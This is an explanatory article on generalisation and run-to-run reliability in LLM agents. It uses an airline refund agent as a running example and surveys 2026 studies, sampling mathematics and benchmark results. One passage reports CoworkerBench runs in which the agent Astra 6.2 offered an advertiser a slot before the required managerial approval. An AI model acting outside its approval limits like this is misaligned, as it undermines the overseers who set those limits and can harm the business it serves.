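# Broader generalisation and run-to-run reliability in LLM agents

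## What generalisation and run-to-run reliability mean for an agent

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by choosing actions one at a time and receiving the result of each. Companies already use such agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Generalisation is an agent's success on tasks, wordings and environments unlike those its developers built or trained it for. Run-to-run reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. An agent that can handle a wide range of requests may still give different answers to two customers who ask for the same thing, and some researchers suspect that this breadth is part of the cause.

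### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers make it into an agent by adding a program called a scaffold, which supplies tools, instructions and memory and turns the model's output into real operations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent.

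The terms "harness" and "scaffold" have no settled meanings. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and modules added to it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for both, because the scaffold's contents change while the agent is running and the two parts do not stay separate in practice. "Scaffold" can also mean everything around the model.

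Suppose an airline's customer service agent has the airline's rules in its instructions and tools to look up customers, open reservations, cancel bookings and issue refunds. Its cancellation rule comes from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents in simulated customer service, and is reproduced in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). The agent may cancel a flight if any one of these is true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. A customer writes that she has fallen ill and wants a refund on an economy ticket she bought three days ago. The agent should refund her because she has insurance that covers illness, but she doesn't think to mention it.

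Two runs of the agent used the same model, instructions and customer message. In one, the agent looks up the customer, opens her reservation, checks all four conditions, finds the insurance, cancels the booking and tells her that her refund is on its way. In the other, it opens the same reservation, sees that the ticket is economy and three days old, and refuses to cancel.

Each run leaves a record of actions and observations, its trajectory or path. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives a compact notation for it. If a₁ is the first action and o₁ the observation that came back, the trajectory after t steps is

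τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

and the agent picks its next action according to

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ),

where x is the task and π is the agent's policy, meaning its tendency to take one action or another in a given situation. The sign "~" stands for "drawn from". The policy attaches probabilities to the possible next actions, and one of them comes up. Everything that has happened so far in the run also feeds into the next choice. So if the agent drafts a refusal at step three, step four starts from a different place than it would have after a look at the insurance field, and the two runs may never meet again.

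### What can be unfamiliar

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, a survey of the field, define generalisability as the ability to keep performance high across varied user instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from the data used to fine-tune the agent (that is, to train it further for its job). For the refund agent, these come to rather different demands:

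- The wording changes. The customer writes "I can't make Friday, what are my options?" and never uses the word refund.
- The task changes. Five people share a booking, two of them still want to fly, and the developers only ever tried the agent on single travellers.
- The environment changes. The airline updates its database and the dates arrive in another format, or the agent has to work on another company's website. Zhang and colleagues' own illustration is an agent that has learned only Delta's booking pages and must find its way around those of Frontier, a budget carrier with other pricing and seat-selection steps.
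- The whole domain changes, and the agent has to settle hotel bookings or insurance claims.

It is harder to judge how far a new task is from familiar ones than this list suggests, because surface resemblance can be a poor guide to what will transfer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied agents that developers train in a few environments and then deploy in many others. It found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks did, even though the household tasks were more realistic.

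Developers who claim that an agent generalises should also say where it does, and many don't. Zhang and colleagues compare one agent that handles objects in various indoor settings, another that does so indoors and outdoors, and a third that works on travel, information and shopping websites. The developers of all three say that their agent generalises, but they mean quite different things by it. Zhang and colleagues want them to specify the domain in which the agent performs well, such as ticket booking within the travel category of web tasks. They add that a general scaffold does not make an agent general. A scaffold may work well in both households and websites if there is training data for each, but an agent trained on household data remains useless on the web.

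### The same text, the same path, the same outcome

Zhang and colleagues' definition requires "consistently high performance", meaning performance that holds up from one task to another. This is different from run-to-run reliability, which concerns repeated runs of a single task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two and argues that findings about one need not hold for the other. A refund agent that handles every type of request correctly nine times out of ten performs very evenly across tasks, but it still unpredictably fails one in ten customers with each type of request.

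Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent that operates a computer through its screen may succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats it, even though neither the task nor the model has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where it also includes stability under altered conditions, well-judged confidence and limits on the harm from failures. Run-to-run reliability is part of what they call consistency.

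But what has to be the same before two runs count as consistent? There are at least three candidates, and people slide between them.

The strictest form of run-to-run reliability requires an agent to produce the same text on every run of the same task. For most purposes this is unnecessary, because "Your refund is on its way" and "We have returned the money to your card" are different strings but equally good replies.

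Runs may follow the same path, meaning that the agent takes the same actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examines separately whether repeated runs select the same tools, use them in the same order, and pass them the same arguments, which are the details in a tool call, such as a reservation number or a sum of money. In the refund case, it hardly matters whether the agent opens the customer's profile before or after the reservation, and a different free-text note in the "reason for cancellation" box is harmless. A different amount in the "refund" box does matter, but a comparison of tool names alone would miss it.

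An agent can also be consistent in its outcome, so that the customer either gets her money every time or never gets it. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate a failure of this consistency with an airline refund request, which an agent approves in three attempts out of five and denies in the other two, although the query and the policy stay the same. If the five attempts were five different customers, the airline would have treated similar cases differently, which would damage its reputation and might expose it to legal liability.

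Two runs of an agent can agree at one level and differ at another. They can take different paths to the same refund, or call the same tools in the same order and refund different amounts. Consistent outcomes can also be incorrect. An agent that refuses every insured customer has perfect outcome consistency but is wrong every time. To be worth wanting, run-to-run reliability therefore has to mean that the agent succeeds dependably, not just that its runs match.

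### Two agents at 60%

The usual way to report an agent's quality is its success rate, the share of test tasks on which it succeeds. Suppose that an airline tries two agents on 100 kinds of request, one run each, and both handle 60 correctly. The fixed agent always succeeds on the same 60 kinds and always fails on the other 40. The chancy agent has a 60% chance on every request, whatever its kind. The single round of tests cannot tell them apart. Repetition can, as the arithmetic for three independent runs of each task shows:

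| | Fixed agent | Chancy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 60% | 60% |
| Success at least once in three runs | 60% | 93.6% |
| Success in all three runs | 60% | 21.6% |

(Benchmarks call the last two figures pass@3 and pass^3.)

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe the general case by giving each task its own success probability ρ and treating each run as a coin flip that succeeds with probability ρ. If a task is picked at random and run once, the variance of the result is the sum of two parts: the variance of ρ across tasks, and the average of ρ(1 − ρ), which is the noise between runs of the same task. For both of the airline's agents, the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The fixed agent's ρ is always 1 or 0, so ρ(1 − ρ) is zero and all the variance is between tasks. The chancy agent's ρ is 0.6 on every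 task, so all the variance is noise between runs. Both agents have the same average success rate, so that average doesn't show how the variance is split.

For an owner, the two agents are very different. The owner of the fixed agent can find out which 40 kinds of request it gets wrong, send those to human staff, and let it handle the rest unattended. Developers can reproduce each failure and work on it, though retrying a failed request won't help because the answer will be the same. The chancy agent has no subset of requests that it can safely handle unattended. If the airline repeats the test, the agent will again succeed on about 60 requests, but only about 36 will have succeeded both times, and a developer trying to reproduce a failure may well see the agent succeed.

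Rabanser and colleagues call the fixed agent far more manageable. That seems right, provided the owner can recognise the bad 40% when it arrives. If the fixed agent fails whenever a customer has paid partly with a voucher, a simple filter will catch those cases. If its failures share no visible feature, the result of a new kind of request is as unpredictable as it would be with the chancy agent. The fixed agent's failures also all fall on the same people, so every customer with a voucher gets the wrong answer until someone notices.

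The chancy agent has the advantage that retries work. Three attempts raise its chance of at least one success from 60% to nearly 94%. But the owner benefits only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones and the bad ones do no damage. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) show in *CoworkerBench* how a bad attempt can do damage. They give an agent a job in a simulated organisation for a day. In one task, it is a television programming director who must not offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed. The best agent in the study, Astra 6.2 at its highest effort setting, passed this task in one of three runs and made the unapproved offer in the other two. In one of the failed runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the email had already reached the customer.

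Real agents fall between the two extremes. Astra 6.2 succeeded on 68.2% of single runs across the 100 tasks in CoworkerBench. On the 94 tasks for which all three runs were graded, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. With the same success rate, both figures would be about 68% if results never changed between runs, and about 97% and 32% if every run had the same chance of success. So Astra 6.2 always solves some tasks and never solves others, but on 34% the result depends on the run. The benchmark may exaggerate this last group somewhat, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once during development. But *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar mixture elsewhere. Of 24 tasks with at least one pass in repeated runs, only 12 passed every time. The variation was also concentrated in some of the tasks.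 The standard deviation of the score between repeats was 0.007 for the median task, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that did vary.

### Why breadth might cost repeatability

A simple refund program reads the reservation number, checks four fixed fields and returns yes or no. It does the same thing on every run, but it stops working if the airline renames one of the fields. A capable agent can find the reservation by its number or through the customer's profile, ask the customer for missing information, and offer a change of flight when a refund is impossible. Having several options lets the agent continue when one is blocked, but it also means the agent may choose a different one on each run, even when none is blocked.

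This leads to the hypothesis that an agent with more ways to do a task adapts better to unfamiliar situations but behaves less consistently from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues suggest something similar when they attribute the variability of larger models to their multiple solution paths.

The hypothesis is more likely to hold for paths than for outcomes. An agent with several workable routes has more ways to act differently from one run to the next. But if every route ends in a correct refund, the variation doesn't affect the customer, and an agent that can fall back on a second route may succeed more reliably than one that cannot. Variety does harm when some routes are worse and the agent cannot tell which, for example when one skips the insurance check. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* also cites earlier work in which models that behave more consistently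 on a repeated task tend to be more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between breadth and repeatability. Experiments are needed to establish whether the tension exists and at which level.

### When sameness matters and when it does not

How consistent an agent must be, and in what respects, depends on the job. Treating customers equally requires consistent outcomes: two people with the same ticket, insurance and illness should both get their refund, whatever order the agent queries the database in. An auditor also needs the order of steps to be consistent. If the agent verifies the customer's identity before the refund in some runs and after it in others, the compliance department has to approve several procedures instead of one, even when every refund was correct. Automated pipelines can require even the wording to stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues mention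 coding agents inside the systems that test and release software after every change, where users expect identical inputs to give identical outputs. A program that reads the agent's reply may break on a change of wording that a person would not notice.

In other work, repetition is a defect. If a brainstorming tool produces the same ten ideas on every request, only the first request is useful. Repetition is also a defect when the user wants one good solution and can check candidates, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. Several different attempts then explore more possible solutions than several copies of one attempt, so the relevant figure is the chancy agent's 94%.

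One agent may face both demands in a single conversation. The airline will want the agent to make the same refund decision for every customer in the same position. If the customer then asks how else she might get home by Sunday, the agent doesn't need to search for connections in the same order each time, and the airline has some reason to prefer that it try more than one order.

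## Why an agent that can do more may also vary more

### How small choices separate two runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. An agent's actions are also pieces of text, such as the name of a tool and the reservation number to look up, so the token probabilities determine how likely each action is. When only one action makes sense, nearly all the probability goes to it, but when several would work, the model usually spreads the probability among them. For example, a refund agent could reasonably begin by looking up either the reservation or the customer's profile, and its model might give the reservation 95% and the profile 5%.

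Two runs both open the reservation with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and both open the profile with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so they make the same first move with probability 0.905. Suppose the job takes 20 steps, each with one preferred action and one alternative at the same odds. The chance that two runs match from start to finish is then 0.905²⁰, or about 14%, even though each run takes the preferred action 95% of the time at every step. That chance rises to 67% if the preferred action has probability 0.99, and to 96% if it has probability 0.999.

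The chance that two runs choose the same action at a step is the sum of the squared probabilities of the available actions. For two equally likely actions that is 1/2, and for four it is 1/4. So an agent that goes from using two actions equally often to using four equally often halves the chance that its runs agree at that step. This is the simplest argument that more capable agents vary more, but it depends heavily on the even split. If the agent strongly prefers one action, knowing others adds little variation. An agent may know ten ways to find a booking and still choose one of them with probability 0.999, in which case two runs will almost always agree at that step.

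Developers can make an agent choose its preferred action more often by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. A temperature of T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.5, odds of 19 to 1 become 361 to 1. If each action were a single token chosen at those odds, the chance of two runs matching at all 20 steps would rise from 14% to about 90%. But lowering the temperature doesn't help where the agent has no preference, because equal odds stay equal. If an agent has no choice at 17 steps and two equally likely actions at each of the other three, two runs match 12.5% of the time (0.5³) at both T = 1 and T = 0.5.

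At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the output can still change when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". Because computers round numbers, a server that adds the same figures in a different order can get a slightly different total. That is enough to put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the text then follows from that word.

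Two runs of an agent can differ more than two recipes can, because the environment responds to what the agent does. Suppose the refund agent looks up the reservation in one run and asks the customer why she is cancelling in another. The customer replies that she has flu and could send a doctor's note. Her message may lead the agent to search the airline's rules on medical documents, which it has no reason to do in the first run. The agent no longer faces the same choices in both runs, so it no longer makes sense to compare their probabilities step by step.

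Runs that diverge sometimes converge again, as when the agent looks up both the profile and the reservation, in either order, before it decides anything. Steps that only read information allow this, but cancelling a booking or sending an email changes the situation the agent must deal with next.

### Generalisation as hidden uncertainty

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, offers deeper reasons to expect this variation than the way models choose text. Its standard mathematical setting, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current state. An MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that the agent takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. If two actions are equally good, the agent loses nothing by always taking the same one.

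Generalisation undermines the assumption. Suppose an agent trained on 50 airlines' websites now has to use a 51st. It can see the whole page but not the rules behind it, such as whether the "cancel" button returns the money or issues a voucher. Either may be consistent with its training. For the agent, the identity of the environment is a hidden part of the state. Using a new website is therefore a partially observed problem (a POMDP), even if each website on its own is fully observed. Researchers call it an *epistemic* POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge, and the website itself may behave the same way every time.

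The formal result assumes that the real environment is drawn from a known distribution of possible environments, and that training supplies evidence about which one it is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each environment given that evidence. An agent's expected reward on the new task is its average reward over these environments, weighted by their probabilities. The policy with the highest average therefore generalises best, though it may not be the best policy for any single environment. It might use a step to find out which environment the agent is in, or avoid an action that is excellent in most environments but disastrous in a few. If the agent cannot remember what it has tried, its best policy may choose some actions at random.

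The theorem describes what an ideal agent would do given a distribution, but nobody can write down that distribution for "all websites". Ordinary training only approximates that ideal. The theorem also does not specify whether the agent should hedge by choosing at random, by remembering or by looking before it acts, and these methods affect repeatability very differently.

### Robustness through many routes

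Another argument for random policies starts from training that rewards randomness directly. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to the ordinary reward. It measures unpredictability by entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the probabilities of the available actions. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The agent learns to maximise

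E[Σ (r + αH)],

where r is the reward at each step, H the entropy of the agent's choice and α the weight of the bonus. In a one-step problem with α = 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to eʳ. Two equally good actions get 50% each, and an action needs a lead of about three units of reward to reach the 95% of the refund example. The agent keeps its options open wherever they are similarly good and commits itself where one is clearly better.

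Learning several ways to do a task can help an agent cope when conditions change. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal on a clear surface, then placed a barrier in the way. The policy from ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still led to the goal, so it often got round the barrier.

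They also prove a general result about an adversary who may change how the environment responds to the agent's actions, within a fixed budget. Maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the agent's reward under the adversary's worst changes. When the agent picks from a discrete set of actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy over the whole task, so the guarantee covers larger changes when the policy varies more.

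The guarantee holds only if rewards are positive, the environment's own randomness has finite entropy, and training uses a "pessimistic" version of the reward the designer cares about. This version is the logarithm of the original reward plus a bonus for states where the environment is hard to predict. The bonus can be ignored if the environment is equally unpredictable everywhere, but is otherwise hard to calculate. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

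Their experiments also suggest the limits of the effect. When a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time after small shifts of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy coped with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger ones. When the experimenters knocked the puck aside mid-task, only the policy with the heaviest entropy bonus withstood the larger knocks.

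In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy moved predictably past hazards at the start and varied its path later, where there was room. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to the ordinary policy could get it around a new obstacle, but also made it stray into the hazards. The equivalent for a refund agent would be to vary the order of its lookups but never the size of the refund.

This is weaker evidence about generalisation than it may seem. Eysenbach and Levine distinguish robustness, which concerns the worst case among similar environments, from generalisation, which concerns average performance in new ones. Their policies also choose actions from the current state alone. The puck-pushing agent has no record of having hit a barrier, so it is protected only if it was already using several routes.

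### Two routes, and an agent that remembers

A small example shows how much depends on memory. Suppose an agent can attempt a task by route A or route B. Route A works in 60% of environments and route B in the other 40%. The agent can't see beforehand which kind of environment it is in, and a failed attempt does no harm.

| Policy | Succeeds at first try | Succeeds within five tries | Average tries needed |
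|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% | No limit: never succeeds in 40% of environments |
| A or B by coin toss, no memory | 50% | 97% | 2 |
| A, then B if A fails | 60% | 100% | 1.4 |

The agent that always takes A gains nothing from trying again. The agent that tosses a coin does worse on its first try, but its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The agent that remembers its earlier tries does as well on its first try as the agent that always takes A, and it never needs more than two tries.

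*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) makes the same case for randomness using the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Someone who always looks in the left jar may never find it. The paper also shows that an agent without memory minimises its average number of tries by choosing each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. For the two routes, that means taking A about 55% of the time. This lowers the average from 2 tries to 1.98, which is hardly worthwhile when remembering the first failure lowers it to 1.4.

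The remembering agent is also deterministic. In a B environment, it tries A, fails and switches to B on every run. More generally, for any partially observed problem of this kind, an agent that remembers its whole history has a best policy that needs no randomness. The agent may need randomness if an opponent can predict its choices, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a fixed choice is easy to exploit. This exception covers a fraudster probing a refund system but not a badly designed website.

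If only the first try counts, randomness has no benefit. An agent that gets one chance to send the right letter should always take route A, because choosing the route by coin toss would make it ten percentage points less likely to succeed.

LLM agents normally have the relevant kind of memory within a run. When a tool call fails, the call and the error message stay in the text that the model reads before its next choice. The formal case for randomness therefore mostly doesn't apply within a run, provided the agent notices the failure. The case is stronger across runs, because a new run usually starts without that record. Even then, giving the next run a note that route A failed would work better than choosing at random.

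### Varying with the situation, and varying without a reason

Now suppose the website's header shows which booking system the site uses, and the agent can read it. The agent takes A where A works and B where B works, and succeeds on the first try everywhere. Its behaviour varies across websites as much as the task requires, but it always does the same thing on any one website.

Information theory has an exact way to separate the two kinds of variety. Let a be the agent's choice and s its situation. Then

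H(a) = I(a; s) + H(a | s).

The total entropy of the agent's choices, H(a), is the sum of I(a; s), the part that depends on the situation, and H(a | s), the part that remains when the situation stays the same. The header-reading agent's choices have a total entropy of 0.97 bits, all of it in I(a; s). The coin-tosser's choices have 1 bit, all of it in H(a | s). Generalisation requires an agent to act differently in different situations, so I(a; s) must be above zero. Run-to-run variation is H(a | s), and an agent can in principle have a lot of either without the other.

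Rabanser and colleagues also score consistency separately from robustness to changed conditions. In their account, a robust agent responds to a tool error by retrying or trying something else, much as the remembering agent switches to B. They treat both properties as independent of raw capability, so even a weak system can be very reliable at the tasks it can do.

Breadth and variation may come together in language models partly because of how the models learn. A model trained to predict text does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If half of the people who describe a procedure start with the profile and half with the reservation, the ideal predictor gives each a 50% probability, and a single agent sampling from it varies between runs as much as those people differ from one another. Training that rewards only success doesn't necessarily remove this variation,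 because it rewards both orders equally when both lead to a correct refund. Experiments are needed to show how reinforcement learning affects variety in practice.

Uncertainty about the situation is probably more important. The model may have learned when to use route A and when to use route B, but on an unfamiliar website the signs may be unclear. If A works on 60% of such websites and B on the other 40%, a good predictor that can't tell them apart will give the routes those probabilities. Sampling then makes about six runs in ten take A and the rest take B, even when the website is identical each time. The model's uncertainty about which kind of website it is on therefore causes variation between runs on the same website. A narrow agent that knows only route A is consistent across runs, but it always fails on the 40% of websites that need B.

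If this account is right, an agent should vary more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. A more capable model won't necessarily vary more overall, because although it has more routes to choose from, it may also be better at recognising which one suits the situation.

### Does deterministic inference harm generalisation?

If variation comes from how the software picks tokens, developers could try to remove it during inference, the process of running a trained model to get an output. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab has shown how to make a model return identical text for identical prompts by stopping other users' requests on the same server from affecting the calculation. According to Joshi and colleagues, the company considers variation in inference a bug and thinks removing it would benefit reproducible research, some kinds of reinforcement learning and businesses that need dependable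 software.

Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite. They see a language model as a distribution over possible answers, and think that insisting on one answer throws away much of what the model can do, including its ability to generalise. They therefore oppose making deterministic inference the normal way to deploy and evaluate models, though they accept that it is indispensable for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for training that must reproduce a model's own outputs exactly.

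Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the answer the model would give most often under sampling. Suppose the refund agent's model has three ways to open its reply. One has probability 0.4 and always leads to a refusal. The other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to a refund. The model would grant the refund 60% of the time under sampling, but greedy decoding refuses every time. Joshi and colleagues call cases like this a "hidden majority". Sometimes the majority answer is correct and sometimes the greedy answer is, so only experiments can show which is more common.

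The researchers tested generalisation in 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and several versions of Llama, on four established language-classification tasks. They altered the wording of each item without changing the right answer, then calculated a robustness ratio, which is accuracy on the altered versions divided by accuracy on the originals. GPT-4o's ratios were between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding and between 0.87 and 0.93 with sampling. Most of the other models also had higher ratios with sampling. There were exceptions, such as Vicuna-7B, a small open model, which did slightly better with greedy decoding when judging whether a text was positive or negative.

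But "sampling" here means taking ten samples and returning the most common answer. This compares one attempt with ten, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from randomness or from the extra attempts. A fair test would compare one greedy answer with one random sample. Majority voting also reduces randomness. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the right one of two labels 60% of the time, and is right about 73% of the time with a vote over nine samples. Two single samples from this model agree 52% of the time, and two nine-sample votes agree 61% of the time. With enough samples per vote, the result would be practically the same on every run.

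The same difficulty affects their test on summaries, in which models had to follow instructions about length, content and style. Mixtral-8×22B, an open model, met all the requirements in 49% of cases with greedy decoding and in 68% when the experimenters took the best of eight samples. They chose the best sample using the same scores that defined success, one of which was based on a comparison with a human-written reference summary. The result shows that a good summary was often among the eight, but a user without the reference would still have to find it. The experimenters also describe a condition with a single random sample, which would have isolated the effect of randomness, but their results table has no figures for it.

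There are other reasons for caution. In another experiment, on judging sentiment and sarcasm, the largest benefit from voting ranged from about 5 to 18 percentage points depending on the model and task. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the strongest of the Llama models in that test, it was only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. The paper's graph of accuracy against the number of samples is still labelled "placeholder". All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026. Each task asked for a single answer, and none involved an agent that could see that its first attempt had failed and try something else.

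Joshi and colleagues have a stronger argument about safety testing. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 16 samples have about a 15% chance of including at least one, but a test of only the greedy answer may show no risk. A company that deploys a model with sampling should therefore test it with sampling. However, there are safety reasons both for and against deploying a deterministic system. If its greedy answer to that prompt is harmless, it will never give the harmful one, but an attacker who finds a harmful prompt can rely on it to work again.

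Developers can make the calculation reproducible without using greedy decoding, but both sides also treat these as a single choice. Software draws its "random" choices from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed and an exactly reproducible calculation, it will draw the same samples again. A developer could take ten seeded samples and return the majority answer, getting both the benefit of the vote and identical output on every run. The experiments by Joshi and colleagues are evidence against relying on one greedy answer, but they don't justify tolerating a server whose answers change with how busy it is.

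Joshi and colleagues propose two looser standards to replace identical output as the goal. The first, distributional reproducibility, requires the frequencies of different answers to stay stable. An agent that approved the same refund request three times in five, week after week, would meet it, so this standard is useful to a researcher but nearly worthless to the customers. The second, semantic stability, allows the wording to change but not the meaning or outcome, which is much closer to what the airline needs.

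Even a deterministic agent can treat customers in the same situation differently, because they rarely send identical text. One writes that she has fallen ill and another that she is unwell, and when the model is almost evenly split between refunding and refusing, the difference in wording can change its decision. The agent will then refund the first customer every time and refuse the second every time, so repeating either request would reveal no variation.

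## Whether more capable models vary more

If extra routes make an agent less repeatable, stronger models should vary more than weaker ones when both are run several times on the same tasks. Four 2026 studies allow this comparison. Three report signs that more capable models vary more, while the fourth found that the most accurate model was also the most repeatable. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as variation.

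### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an agent browses the web, reads files and runs code to find a short factual answer. Each also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Every model attempted every task five times.

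Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases. Overall reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Overall reliability only partly reflects how much repeated runs vary, because it averages three scores: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. The consistency score is itself an average over outcomes, paths and the resources each run uses.

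The comparison by model size is more relevant. Larger models were more reliable overall, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. This pattern led Rabanser and colleagues to suggest that larger models vary because they have multiple solution paths. *Key Findings* on their project's website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, presents this explanation as fact. Neither source counts the solution paths available to any model, and two features of the study could produce the same pattern without multiple paths.

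Temperature may explain some of the larger models' extra variation. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero so that sampling would not add variation. But reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they act, don't let users set a temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings, which usually involve sampling. The study classes six of its models as reasoning models and five as small, efficient ones, with no overlap. All the small models therefore ran at temperature zero, while six of the ten larger ones probably did not. The results may still describe what a customer would see, since customers can't change the setting either, but they can't show that the extra variation comes from having more routes.

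A weak model can also get a high outcome score, because a task gets full marks when all five runs agree, even if all five fail. An agent that succeeds on 20% of runs can't score below 0.36, however erratic it is, whereas one that succeeds on half of them can score close to zero. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GAIA, where some models became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed every time.

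The project's website has separate scores for paths and outcomes, which allow a closer look. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on GAIA* covers an earlier set of 12 agents. The two most accurate, at 71.5% and 74.7%, scored only 0.54 and 0.49 for taking their actions in the same order from run to run, where 1 would mean an identical order. An agent with 28.1% accuracy scored 0.73. Across all 12 agents, the correlation between accuracy and this score is −0.55. The same calculation for the 13 agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives +0.68. (Neither correlation appears on the website; both are new calculations from its figures.)

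The more accurate agents tended to order their actions less consistently on GAIA and more consistently on τ-bench. Both correlations are imprecise because there were so few agents, and there are clear exceptions. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, that model succeeded on 67.7% of τ-bench runs and scored 0.73 for order, the same order score as an agent that succeeded on 32.1%. The difference between the benchmarks makes sense, since the airline's tools and rules in τ-bench leave few sensible ways to handle a request, while an agent researching a GAIA question on the web can start almost anywhere. Rabanser and colleagues also found that Gemini and Claude models took far more actions on GAIA's harder tasks, and longer runs can differ in more places.

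Accuracy and outcome consistency are barely correlated (0.08 on GAIA and 0.25 on τ-bench). These correlations are less trustworthy than the path figures because the outcome scores probably predate a correction that Rabanser and colleagues made to their calculation.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's later figures for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, show that consistency depends heavily on the task. The model has an overall consistency of 0.84 and an accuracy of 79.5% on one benchmark, apparently τ-bench, and 0.61 and 62.8% on the other, apparently GAIA. If those labels are right, GPT-5.5 is more consistent than all 13 earlier agents on τ-bench but less consistent than most of the 12 earlier agents on GAIA, although the correction may affect this comparison too.

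### A larger share of a smaller error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time. Their interest is in safety. A capable system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be dangerous in one way, and a system that failed erratically would be dangerous in another, more like an industrial accident. To tell these apart, they split a model's error into two parts:

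error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, with both summed over all tasks. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

The formula is easiest to follow for a test that an agent either passes or fails, as in the study's coding tasks. Suppose the agent passes with probability p, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is therefore

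Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p).

Error-incoherence is also the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt would succeed if the agent tried the same test again. Hägele and colleagues don't describe it this way, but it follows from their formula. Error-incoherence is 0 for the fixed agent, which always fails on the same 40 kinds of request, and 60% for the chancy agent, which has a 60% chance of success on every request.

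A share of the error can rise while the variation itself falls. Suppose an airline replaces its refund agent with a better one:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error (share of runs that fail) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 60% |

If the airline ran 100 requests twice each, about ten would fail on the first run and succeed on the second with the old agent, and about six with the new one. The new agent is therefore more repeatable as well as more accurate. Its error-incoherence is higher because the upgrade removed most of the consistent mistakes but a smaller share of the erratic ones. A developer might find the remaining failures harder to reproduce, but customers get more equal treatment.

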